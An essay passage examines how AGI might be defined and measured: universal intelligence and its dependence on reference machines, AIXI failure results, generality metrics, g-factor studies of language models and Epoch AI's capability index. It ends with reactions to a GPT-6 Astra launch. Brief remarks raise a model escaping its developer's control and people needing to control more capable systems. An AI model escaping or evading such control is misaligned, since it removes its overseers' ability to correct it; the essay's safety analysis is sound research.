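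Karnofsky can answer that his detailed definition mostly concerns what AI could do, so people could apply it before the change happens. Early effects can also serve as warnings. For example, Sarma and colleagues' proposed trigger, AI doing more than half of AI research, would be visible inside a few companies well before it appeared in national statistics.

Effects also depend on adoption. A model that only its developer can use has almost no effect on wages or output, but it could escape the developer's control, or a foreign government could steal it. A definition based on economic effects would miss this model.

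Thresholds for dangerous capabilities also depend on circumstances, though less heavily. A model that can break into a well-protected network now may fail once defenders have better tools. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this problem with fixed baselines. It measures help with biological threats against the tools available in 2021, and faster research against the pace of 2024, much as Karnofsky fixed his list of tasks to 2016. Without fixed baselines, each new model would look harmless because it was only slightly more useful than the last.

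Testing models with their safeguards off, as the AI Security Institute did, also helps to separate what a model can do from how it is deployed. Developers can run such a test before anyone outside the company has used the model, while they can still decide not to release it.

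## Whether one score over all environments is meaningful

Legg and Hutter have to make a choice to define their score, just as anyone who lists dangerous capabilities has to choose what to include. They hoped to avoid this kind of choice by counting every computable environment and taking the weights from the theory of computation, but the weights depend on which reference machine they choose, meaning the computer on which they measure the length of programs.

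### How a few bits can reverse a ranking

Changing the reference machine matters little when descriptions are long. Any universal computer can run another's programs using a translator. If the translator is 500 bits long, something that takes 10,000 bits to describe on the old machine takes at most 10,500 on the new one. The increase is at most 500 bits for any description, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as descriptions get longer.

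The choice of reference machine also matters fairly little for prediction. Leike and Hutter explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an ideal predictor that favors simple programs makes a limited number of errors on any computable sequence of digits. Changing the reference machine raises that limit only by a constant. The predictor may start badly, but its predictions improve as it observes more of the sequence.

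Universal intelligence is more sensitive because complexity is an exponent in the formula, so a shift of 10 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Changing the machine can also make some environments simpler and others more complex. The table shows the invented specialist and learner from the earlier toy example under a second reference machine.

| Environment | K on old machine | K on new machine | Specialist's V | Learner's V |
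|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Second | 4 | 12 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Third | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

On the old machine, the learner scores 0.175 and the specialist about 0.001. On the new one, the specialist scores 0.25 and the learner scores 0.6/1,024 + 0.4/4,096, or about 0.0007. Neither agent has changed, and no environment's complexity has changed by more than 8 bits.

### A scale on which AIXI fails

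Leike and Hutter prove that even AIXI, the ideal agent at the top of the scale, can end up at the bottom. A version of AIXI built on an ordinary reference machine takes a particular first action. There is an environment where only the first action matters: an agent that starts with AIXI's action gets zero reward forever, and an agent that starts with any other action gets full reward forever.

If this environment now gets a weight of 0.999 and all the others share the remaining 0.001 in their old proportions, AIXI scores at most 0.001, because it earns nothing in this environment. Every agent that always starts with a different action scores at least 0.999, however badly it acts afterwards. Only an agent that chooses its first action at random could score in between.

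The new weights meet the formal requirements because every environment still has some weight. Dividing the other environments' weights by 1,000 is equivalent to adding about 10 bits to each of their programs. A machine could do this by reserving a very short code for the favored environment and requiring a 10-bit prefix before any other program.

The favored environment is simple. An ordinary machine would give it and its mirror image, where AIXI's first action leads to full reward, similar weights, so the two would roughly cancel out. The new machine gives the mirror image almost no weight, so they don't cancel out.

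AIXI does badly here because it can't recover from its first action. A predictor that guesses one digit wrong can do better on the next, but an agent's mistake may make every good outcome unreachable, so the reassuring result about prediction doesn't apply to agents.

If AIXI used the new reference machine, it would choose a different first action and get the top score. So AIXI is the most intelligent agent only when it and the examiner use the same machine. Leike and Hutter also prove that if the examiner keeps an ordinary machine but AIXI uses a bad one, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

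### Making inactivity look intelligent

For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which that policy scores almost as high as AIXI. For doing nothing, one such machine gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally until the agent does something, then gives it zero reward forever.

With enough weight on this environment, AIXI will also do nothing, provided it expects to earn at least some small reward by doing so. It never learns whether the threat is real, because it would have to act to find out, and nothing it observes while inactive is evidence against the threat. AIXI has the top score on its own machine, so an agent that behaves the same way for long enough must score nearly as well.

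Leike and Hutter call such a machine's weights a "dogmatic prior" because they make AIXI follow an arbitrary policy to avoid losing all future reward. That policy can be worse than guessing. For example, AIXI might keep predicting binary digits in a way that is right only a third of the time, when guessing at random would be right half the time.

These results also weaken the best independent evidence for the scale, Hutter's proof about AIXI's long-run performance. The proof covers only some sets of computable environments, including one where an agent can always return to any earlier situation, so no mistake is permanent. It can't cover all computable environments, because no agent can eventually do as well as possible in every one.

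Making AIXI explore more would reduce its dependence on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter discuss a version that explores more and eventually approaches the best possible average performance with any reference machine. But it has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are probably very harmful or dangerous. It could even meet this standard by falling into an inescapable trap, where it is easy to do as well as any agent could. Safety researchers are unlikely to want to call that behavior ideal.

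### The search for a natural machine

One reply is that nobody would choose such strange machines. Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected switching between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. A worst case doesn't show that sensible machines would often rank agents differently, and the approximate tests by Legg and Veness ranked simple agents in the expected order.

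However, this reply must explain which machines count as natural. One proposal is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some trusted machine. This limits how much bias a machine can introduce, but it leaves open which machine to trust. The limit may also be too weak to exclude the machine on which AIXI did badly. That machine could run any ordinary program with only about 10 extra bits. The translator in the other direction mainly has to describe the favored policy, and "do nothing" has a very short description.

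Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, looked for a way to weight universal computers that didn't depend on any choice of machine. He studied a random process in which the computers keep emulating one another, on the idea that an unnatural computer should be hard to emulate and so should come up rarely. If the process settled into stable proportions, these would provide the weights. He proved that no such proportions exist for the set of all computers, and he thinks the reason suggests that every other attempt of this kind must fail too. Restricting the set might help, but someone would have to choose the restriction.

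*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that choosing a machine is equivalent to choosing a scheme for encoding programs as strings of bits. This makes the problem a little easier, because people may agree more readily on a natural way of writing programs than on a natural computer. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) offers tools for checking whether different programming languages produce similar measures of complexity, and notes that researchers have used "natural" in many senses. Agreement among familiar languages would be useful but limited evidence, because people designed those languages for their own purposes.

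### Simple environments and an imaginary election

Even with a natural machine, environments of 100 bits or less would dominate the score. Their exact share depends on the machine, because each more complex environment has a tiny weight but there are very many of them. Samuel Alexander objects to this dominance in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, since almost all environments are more complex than 100 bits.

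His point is most troubling for the environments people care about. Even if an office job could be described in 1,000 bits, which is surely far too few, mastering it would add less than one part in 10³⁰⁰ to an agent's score. An agent could therefore lack every skill that would make it dangerous in an office and still score almost as high, unless the same weakness also showed up in much simpler environments.

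Alexander suggests treating environments as voters instead. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward there, or for a tie. A voting method should pick an agent if every environment votes for it, and its choice between two agents should not depend on how the environments rank a third. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with finitely many voters and at least three candidates, only a dictatorship meets both conditions. Here, that would mean one environment decided every comparison.

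Performance in a single environment would be a poor measure of intelligence. Alexander shows that for any agent in an environment without randomness, another agent could get the same reward by repeating the same actions from memory, ignoring everything it observed.

With infinitely many voters, voting methods without a dictator do exist. Each depends on a "free ultrafilter", a rule for deciding which collections of environments are large enough to win the vote. Mathematicians have proved that nobody can write down an explicit example of such a rule, and different rules can rank the same agents differently. Alexander accepts this and argues that if a definition unavoidably depends on arbitrary choices, they should be stated openly as adjustable settings.

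Leike and Hutter prove that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. A ranking that uses this standard instead of weights or votes therefore never places one agent above another. Whenever two agents behave differently, some environment gives full reward forever for the first agent's choice and zero forever for the second's, and another environment does the opposite. So any useful ranking has to count some environments for more than others.

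### No free lunch

Equal weights wouldn't work either, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, if every possible problem counts equally, all learning methods perform equally well on average.

Suppose a sequence starts 0, 0, 0 and an agent has to predict the next two digits, which could be 00, 01, 10 or 11. An agent that expects the pattern to continue predicts 00 and gets 2, 1, 1 and 0 digits right in these four cases, an average of 1. An agent that expects the pattern to reverse predicts 11 and gets 0, 1, 1 and 2 right, also an average of 1. Past experience can't improve the average score because every possible future counts equally.

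Some critics have concluded from the theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they give simple environments more weight. For example, if the continuation 00 had a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each, the first agent would average 1.2 correct digits and the contrary agent 0.8.

An intelligent agent can still fail in some environments. Suppose a man lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" The player gets the note only by saying yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player will be saying yes, but this time the man will shoot anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say no and survive. If all environments had equal weight, this game would count as much as the version without a gun. On an ordinary reference machine, the gun takes extra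 bits to describe, so the deadly version counts for less and saying yes scores better on average.

This is a good answer to the theorem, but it isn't enough to justify a particular set of weights. The weight 2^−K favors environments that are simple *on the chosen machine*, and so does the scale on which AIXI fails. Leike and Hutter describe a machine that brings back the equal average. Each of its programs begins with a string of bits that determines which of the agent's first actions are reversed. Every pattern of reversals has the same weight, so the agent's choices during that period make no difference on average. If only the rewards from that period count, all agents get the same score.

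Occam's razor is a reason to prefer simple environments only once people agree on what counts as simple. Most people share some sense of this, partly because they live in the same world.

### Whether humans are general

If no agent can do well everywhere, perhaps people aren't general either. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that people aren't general, but are good at what evolution needed them to do and overlook everything else. Walking feels easier to us than chess, but it was much harder to get computers to do. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since it is no longer difficult to write a program that beats him. Some animals navigate by echolocation, which people can't do well.

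Goldfeder and colleagues think a useful definition of AGI must describe something feasible, use the word "general" consistently, and let people measure progress. They find that well-known definitions fail at least one of these tests.

| Definition | Problem | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Infeasible | No finite system could be strong in every computable environment |
| Morris and colleagues | Infeasible | Performing well at such a broad range of tasks, without adapting to each, would take unlimited resources |
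| Hendrycks and colleagues | Inconsistent | Human abilities aren't general |
| Chollet | Inconsistent | He calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense |
| OpenAI's charter | Unmeasurable | Testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks |

The objection that universal intelligence is infeasible is stronger against using it as a goal than against using it as a scale. Nobody can jump infinitely high, but height is still a good way to compare high jumpers. Similarly, Legg and Hutter can measure agents against an ideal that none will reach. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. Their argument assumes that the system treats all tasks equally, which universal intelligence doesn't reward.

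The charge of inconsistency is partly about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field. That may be true, but safety researchers need to know how a machine compares with people, because people would have to control it. Similarly, if the question is whether a machine can beat Carlsen at chess, it doesn't help to know that he is objectively bad at the game.

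In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the two argue that the brain is general in the same sense as a universal computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither universal nor general in this sense, because real people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

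Whether people look general or specialized depends on which problems count, and neither side's standard seems right. With unlimited time and memory, even a very simple computer can run any program, so that kind of universality doesn't distinguish a brain from a cheap laptop. Learning is more demanding than running a program, but the conditions Hassabis allows are so generous that they hide most of the differences that matter. The phrase "a tiny fraction of all possible problems" gives every problem equal weight, as in the no-free-lunch theorem, but nearly all of those problems are patternless and nobody has any reason to solve them.

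Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would have this if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns new tasks. Their proposal shares the advantages of Chollet's definition but drops his view that people should be the benchmark.

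However, the new definition has trouble with the paper's own tests. Learning speed varies between tasks, so an overall measure still needs a list of tasks and a weight for each. The paper limits tasks outside the human range to those with "utility", but deliberately leaves that word undefined, mentioning economic value and social agreement as possible meanings. The choice of which tasks matter, which Legg and Hutter tried to avoid through mathematics, now depends on what "utility" means.

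They also predict that specialized AIs will outperform general ones, so that protein folding and laundry folding would be done by different systems. AlphaFold's success with proteins supports this prediction. Their claim that errors build up and make language models brittle over long tasks fits less well with recent models, some of which can finish a week's worth of software work. As they acknowledge, a general system can also contain specialized parts. Someone defending a computer network against an attack by such a system would face all of those parts together.

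### What the relativity theorems prove

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that nobody can meaningfully call a system an AGI without specifying the possible tasks, how often each comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. A system then counts as an AGI if it meets nine requirements, including breadth, the ability to transfer skills, robustness and respect for constraints.

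This is a sensible way to make a claim precise. But Majumdar draws much stronger conclusions from it, and the proofs don't support all of them.

The proof that generality is relative compares two extreme mixes of tasks, one containing only a task the agent does well and the other only a task it does badly. An agent can obviously pass on the first and fail on the second, just as a chess program passes a test consisting only of chess. The proof shows that the mix of tasks can matter, but not that two broad, realistic mixes would give different verdicts.

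Majumdar also says that arbitrarily small changes in the mix can make a system stop counting as an AGI. The theorem itself requires the change to be larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. If the definition lets a system fail on 5% of tasks, more than 5% of the mix must change before the theorem guarantees that the system loses its status. A system that already fails on 4.9% of tasks could lose its status after a tiny change, but the same is true of any system that barely passes a test.

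The proof about robustness has a more serious flaw. It works only if the definition of robustness allows no failures. Majumdar claims that a system can't be robust if a disturbance harms its performance on any share of tasks. But if the definition allows harm on 5% of tasks and the disturbance harms performance on 1%, the system is still robust.

Finally, Majumdar uses Rice's theorem to argue that no program can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it is an AGI. Under the theorem, no program can correctly answer a non-trivial question about the behavior of every program. But the theorem depends on some programs being able to run forever, and Majumdar's agents have limited time and memory. With a finite list of tasks of limited length, an examiner could in principle run every case, though it might take impractically long. Even where the theorem applies, it only rules out a method that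 works for every possible agent, so people can still gather good evidence about a particular system.

Majumdar's conclusion that some forms of recursive self-improvement are "ill-posed" is therefore not reassuring, because it applies only to an AI that has to certify that its successor is an AGI. An AI could improve its successors by checking whether they write better code or run better experiments. Majumdar accepts that an agent can improve its performance on the tasks it observes.

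### Environments like ours

The one-sentence definition doesn't mention programs, bits or reference machines, so it can still hold even though the equation doesn't provide a neutral score. But "a wide range of environments" needs a more definite meaning. For safety research, the best candidate is the range of environments an AI system could plausibly encounter in our world, such as computer networks, laboratories, markets and conversations with people.

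Alexander defends counting environments that will never exist when measuring intelligence. He imagines a world chess champion trapped on the sinking *Titanic*, who will never play again but seems no less intelligent. This is a reasonable view of intelligence, but safety researchers care more about what a system could do in situations that might arise.

Restricting the range of environments makes some comparisons independent of the weights. If a new model does at least as well as its predecessor in every environment on a realistic list, and better in a few, it gets a higher overall score with any positive weights. That never happens over all computable environments, because some of them give low scores to whatever the better model does.

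Other comparisons still depend on human judgment. Suppose one system scores 0.9 at breaking into networks and 0.3 at persuading people, while another scores 0.5 and 0.6. With equal weights, the first system leads 0.60 to 0.55. If persuasion counts twice as much, the second leads about 0.57 to 0.50. Researchers could publish both results or report the two abilities separately, but they can't determine which system is more capable overall by mathematics alone.

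The narrower reading loses much of the appeal of universal intelligence, because it can't rank every possible agent on one scale and it depends on human interests. Its list of environments may also go out of date as AI changes the world, or omit a situation in which a system is unexpectedly strong.

None of this weakens Everitt and colleagues' argument about control, which requires an AI system to outdo people only in the world they share. Testing for that superiority is harder. Researchers could make scores less dependent on arbitrary weights by leaving out environments where mistakes can be permanent, where AIXI did so badly. But our world is one of those environments, and its permanent mistakes, such as releasing a dangerous pathogen, are the ones safety researchers most want to prevent. The definition therefore has to include such environments, even though researchers can test systems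 only in simulations of them.

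## Whether generality and capability are one quantity or two

An agent's universal intelligence can rise because it gets better at tasks it could already do or because it learns to do new ones. The score doesn't distinguish the two, although safety researchers might respond to them differently. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) proposes measuring capability and generality separately. One number may be enough, though, if the evidence shows that AI models that are good at one thing are nearly always good at everything else.

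### Success plotted against difficulty

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues start by ranking tasks by difficulty, h. At each difficulty they record the share of tasks that an agent solves, ψ(h). They plot these shares as a curve, which usually falls as the tasks get harder. Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Spread, S, measures how far the curve departs from a sheer drop, in which the agent solves everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond it:

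S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

For a given capability, M is larger when more of the agent's successes are on hard tasks. Generality is 1/S, so an agent with a smaller spread is more general. The table compares three invented agents with the same capability.

| Agent | Tasks it solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All tasks up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
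| B | Half of the tasks at every difficulty up to 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| C | Only tasks between difficulty 5 and 10 | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

For agent A, the area is 5 × 1 = 5 and M is 12.5, so the spread is √(25 − 25) = 0. For agent B, the area is 10 × 0.5 = 5 and M is 25, so the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5. On a generality scale adjusted to run from −1 to 1, the three agents score 1, 0 and −1.

Measuring generality by difficulty avoids having to decide how to group tasks. If we instead counted the kinds of task an agent can do, the result would depend on the grouping. A student who knows algebra but no geometry looks uneven if these are separate subjects, and average if both count as mathematics. Under either grouping, the student will fail even easy geometry questions, which lowers the left end of the curve and increases the spread.

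Researchers still have to choose a measure of difficulty, and the choice can change the results. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analyzed 419 programs that identify species of iris from the size of their petals and sepals. With one measure of difficulty, the more capable programs tended to be less general. With another, they tended to be slightly more general, and a different program was the most general. The problem is worse when comparing people with AI, because they find different things hard. Most people do very well on the ARC-AGI grid puzzles and no better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models have done well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles.

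High generality makes an agent predictable. If agent A solves a task, it will also solve any easier one, and if it fails a task, it will fail any harder one. Neither inference works for agent B. A developer's argument that a model is safe because it failed tests of dangerous capabilities is therefore stronger for a general model than for an uneven one. An uneven model might fail an easy hacking task and succeed at a hard one.

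Hernández-Orallo and colleagues hope that measuring generality will help people build safer general systems whose limited resources keep their capability low. High generality isn't dangerous in itself. Agent B is less general than agent A, but it may be more dangerous, because it solves half the tasks that are too hard for agent A, and we can't tell which half from its generality or capability score.

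### People, rats and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied their measures to people, other animals and AI systems. The table gives some of their results, using the rescaled version of generality.

| Test | Subjects | Average generality | Correlation between generality and capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter sequences | 48 people and 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
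| Recognizing objects | People, macaques and neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering smells | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |

The letter sequences came from the C-Test. Two programs designed to find arithmetic patterns were very capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult sequences but failed easy ones that followed another kind of rule. But in a benchmark that compared people with Q-learning programs, the programs were about as capable as the people and more general.

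In nine of the paper's 13 analyses, the correlation between generality and capability was between −0.2 and 0.2, so an agent's capability was a poor predictor of its generality in those analyses. The two rose together in the object-recognition test, where people scored highest on both, but that test covered a narrow range of difficulties, which may have produced the correlation.

This is good evidence that generality and capability can vary separately, but it is less useful for judging AGI. Most of the tests covered one kind of task, and being equally good at all easy mazes is a very limited sort of generality. The AI systems were also much narrower than today's language models.

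### The g factor in people

Psychologists study general intelligence differently. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, by Ilić and Gignac (2023), gives the average correlation between tests as about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

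Factor analysis and principal component analysis summarize such correlations with a few underlying scores that account for as much of the variation between people as possible. If ten tests all correlated with one another at 0.5, for example, the best single score would account for 55% of the variation. In real human data, the largest factor, called g, typically accounts for 40% to 50%.

The correlations could arise without a single ability causing them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes g as a statistical regularity from g as a cause, such as the "mental energy" Spearman proposed. Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that tests might correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities. Suppose the mind has 100 unrelated abilities and each test uses 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25, and their scores will correlate at about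 0.5, even though there is no general ability. Another theory is that abilities help one another develop. For example, reading well makes it easier to learn history.

The g factor also describes a population, not an individual. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that a population with a strong g may include a few extreme specialists. Conversely, some people who took their maze test were very general, even though no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variation. A strong common factor among AI models therefore doesn't show that any particular model is general.

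### One factor or three in AI models

Early studies of AI models disagreed about how many factors there are. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analyzed 29 language models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, predicting the next word, and reasoning. Together these explained 82% of the variation. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting words, so this training may improve one ability and harm another. With so few models, the statistical fit was poor.

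Ilić and Gignac analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found one general factor that explained 66% of the variation. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, much higher than in people. The choice of tests may explain some of this, since nine of the 12 came from the academic test MMLU and none measured spatial ability. The researchers also left open whether the factor reflected intelligence or only what the models had already learned.

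In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) studied 77 models from 21 families on eight standard AI benchmarks. The largest principal component of the scores explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the top three explained about 97%. Using only a few numbers for each model, and only models weaker than GPT-3.5, the researchers accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent, which is the kind of prediction safety researchers need.

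The *ADELE technical blog* attributes some of the disagreement between these studies to their choice of tests. Factor analysis can find all the relevant abilities only if the tests cover most of them. Psychologists needed decades to assemble such a set of tests for people, and the right set for AI may be different.

### Epoch AI's common scale

The research group Epoch AI has made the most use of a single number. With two researchers from Google DeepMind, its staff put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*). The method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, then predicts the model's score:

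score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 1.60 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 would score 50% and GPT-5 about 89%. Because harder benchmarks have higher difficulty values on the same scale, researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

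Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't really capture a model's abilities, but they used one to see how well the simplest method would work. Their capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

The group now publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. A trend that regular is useful for forecasting, but a steady rise in the index doesn't have to mean a steady rise in what models can do. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, in which going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same improvement as going from 115 to 130.

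Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the largest component, the common dimension, explained about half of the variation in scores. It also finds a second, borderline component that combined strength at agentic tasks with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. This component is called "Claudiness" because the models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

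Two studies found a larger common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, and suggests that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, and the largest component explained 79% of the variation in scores.

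| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation explained by the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
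| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different statistical methods. The two lowest percentages come from studies with relatively varied tests, which suggests that using a narrow range of tests makes models look more uniform.

Zhu also tested whether extra factors improve predictions. He took the four benchmarks that measured paid professional work or tool use, hid one at a time, and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. An average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. This small improvement reversed when he used a different family of prediction methods, so one number captured most of the information the benchmarks carried about one another.

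### Uneven profiles

Abilities can share a strong common factor and still have large gaps between them. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind call frontier models "jagged" because they perform like experts on many hard tasks and fail at others that most people find simple. The researchers want developers to measure this unevenness, partly for safety. For example, models can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't reliably tell the time, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as reported by VentureBeat (2026).

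Factor analysis would miss such a gap if all the models shared it, because correlations measure how models differ from one another, not how one model's abilities compare with a person's. If every model scored 60 points lower at reading clocks than at mathematics, the two scores would correlate perfectly, since a model that scored higher at mathematics would score higher at reading clocks by the same amount.

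A single score also hides differences between models. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* reported that most generations of Claude were better at software engineering than their overall scores implied. Claude's weakness at mathematics had nearly disappeared in Opus 4.6 and 4.7, whose mathematics scores were within a point of their overall scores. Such gaps may therefore be temporary, but a dangerous ability could do a lot of damage before the model's other abilities caught up.

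AI hacking ability has already moved ahead in this way. To attack a computer system, someone must find a weakness and then write an exploit, a program or input that takes advantage of it. In June 2026 Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test writing exploits, and found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

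### Shared training, scale and release dates

The common factor might come from the way companies build models. In what Epoch AI calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In what it calls a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and companies pay for all of that work. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

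Scale explains part of the pattern. Within each family of models, Ruan and colleagues found that the largest component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. In Ilić and Gignac's data, general ability correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters (the values it learns in training). Both findings fit the deep world, in which more computing power improves one general ability. They also fit the contingent world, because companies train their largest models on more data about every subject.

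Krakauer points out that language models train on overlapping internet text, and that companies improve them with known benchmarks in mind. Neither is true of human test-takers to the same degree. He also notes that early models tend to be bad at everything and later ones good at everything, which inflates correlations. A small invented example shows how strong this effect can be.

| Model | Year | Programming | Mathematics |
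|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| Q | 2023 | 30 | 20 |
| R | 2026 | 80 | 90 |
| S | 2026 | 90 | 80 |

Across all four models, programming and mathematics scores correlate at about 0.95. But within each year, the model with the higher programming score has the lower mathematics score. The overall correlation might therefore badly mislead someone comparing models from the same year, as a regulator usually would.

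Zhu tried to remove this effect by adjusting every score for the model's release date. After the adjustment, the largest factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the change ran from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, so it's unclear from this study how much of the factor is due to time. The effect of time also partly reflects real improvements in newer models.

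Krakauer compared models within shorter periods. On four benchmarks, the largest component explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024, when companies began to specialize in reasoning. The drop might mean AI abilities were becoming less correlated. But the second group had only four models, far too few to establish a trend, and the larger studies from 2026 still found a dominant factor.

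These studies cover language models, which are similar enough to take the same written tests, so they can't show whether the correlation would hold for systems built differently. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, and a population with many such systems would have a much weaker common factor. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that anyone can change a population of AI systems by adding copies of one specialist. Researchers have also found a general factor in dogs, deer and orangutans, so it isn't unique to language models, but those animals all have brains that evolved to cope with a variety of problems.

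A better test would be to train similar models on different subjects and see which untrained abilities improve. Epoch AI suggests another test, which is to find a benchmark that measures something unusual and check whether scores on it follow the common dimension. But outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't tell what would be unusual.

### Forecasting dangerous abilities

If one factor dominates, a single notion of intelligence works well for forecasting. Developers could use a model's overall score to estimate its skill at hacking or biology before testing either, and a government could require closer testing above a certain score. Researchers could also talk about "more intelligent" systems, as the broad definition leads them to, without losing much information.

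If abilities are largely separate, a system can gain dangerous ones in any order. A company could train a model intensively on biology and end up with one that could help make a weapon, even though its overall score had hardly changed. The order in which a system gains skills, which Morris and colleagues worried about in 2023, would depend partly on commercial choices. Developers would need separate tests for each danger, like those in the frontier safety frameworks.

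The evidence for current language models favors a strong common factor, but not one strong enough to replace those tests. An index that explains 77% of the variation, as in Zhu's study, still has a typical error of nearly half a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a model that the index places at the 50th percentile will fall below the 32nd or above the 68th about a third of the time. That may be accurate enough to predict average progress, but not to decide whether a particular model is safe to release, because the models that most need attention have a dangerous ability far above what their overall score predicts.

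An index also covers only what its benchmarks measure. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so the staff had to add 34 to measure hacking ability. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialized model may get a low overall score even if it is very capable in its own field, such as hacking.

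## What the definitions say about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang announced on X that AGI had arrived.

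Brockman was vague about which model counted as AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said it might be the previous model, Astra or the next one. He had once expected everyone to recognize the moment AGI arrived, but people turned out to have their own definitions. His colleagues also had their own definitions. According to the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman had said about a week earlier that OpenAI hadn't quite reached AGI, and chief research officer Mark Chen put it 80% of the way there.

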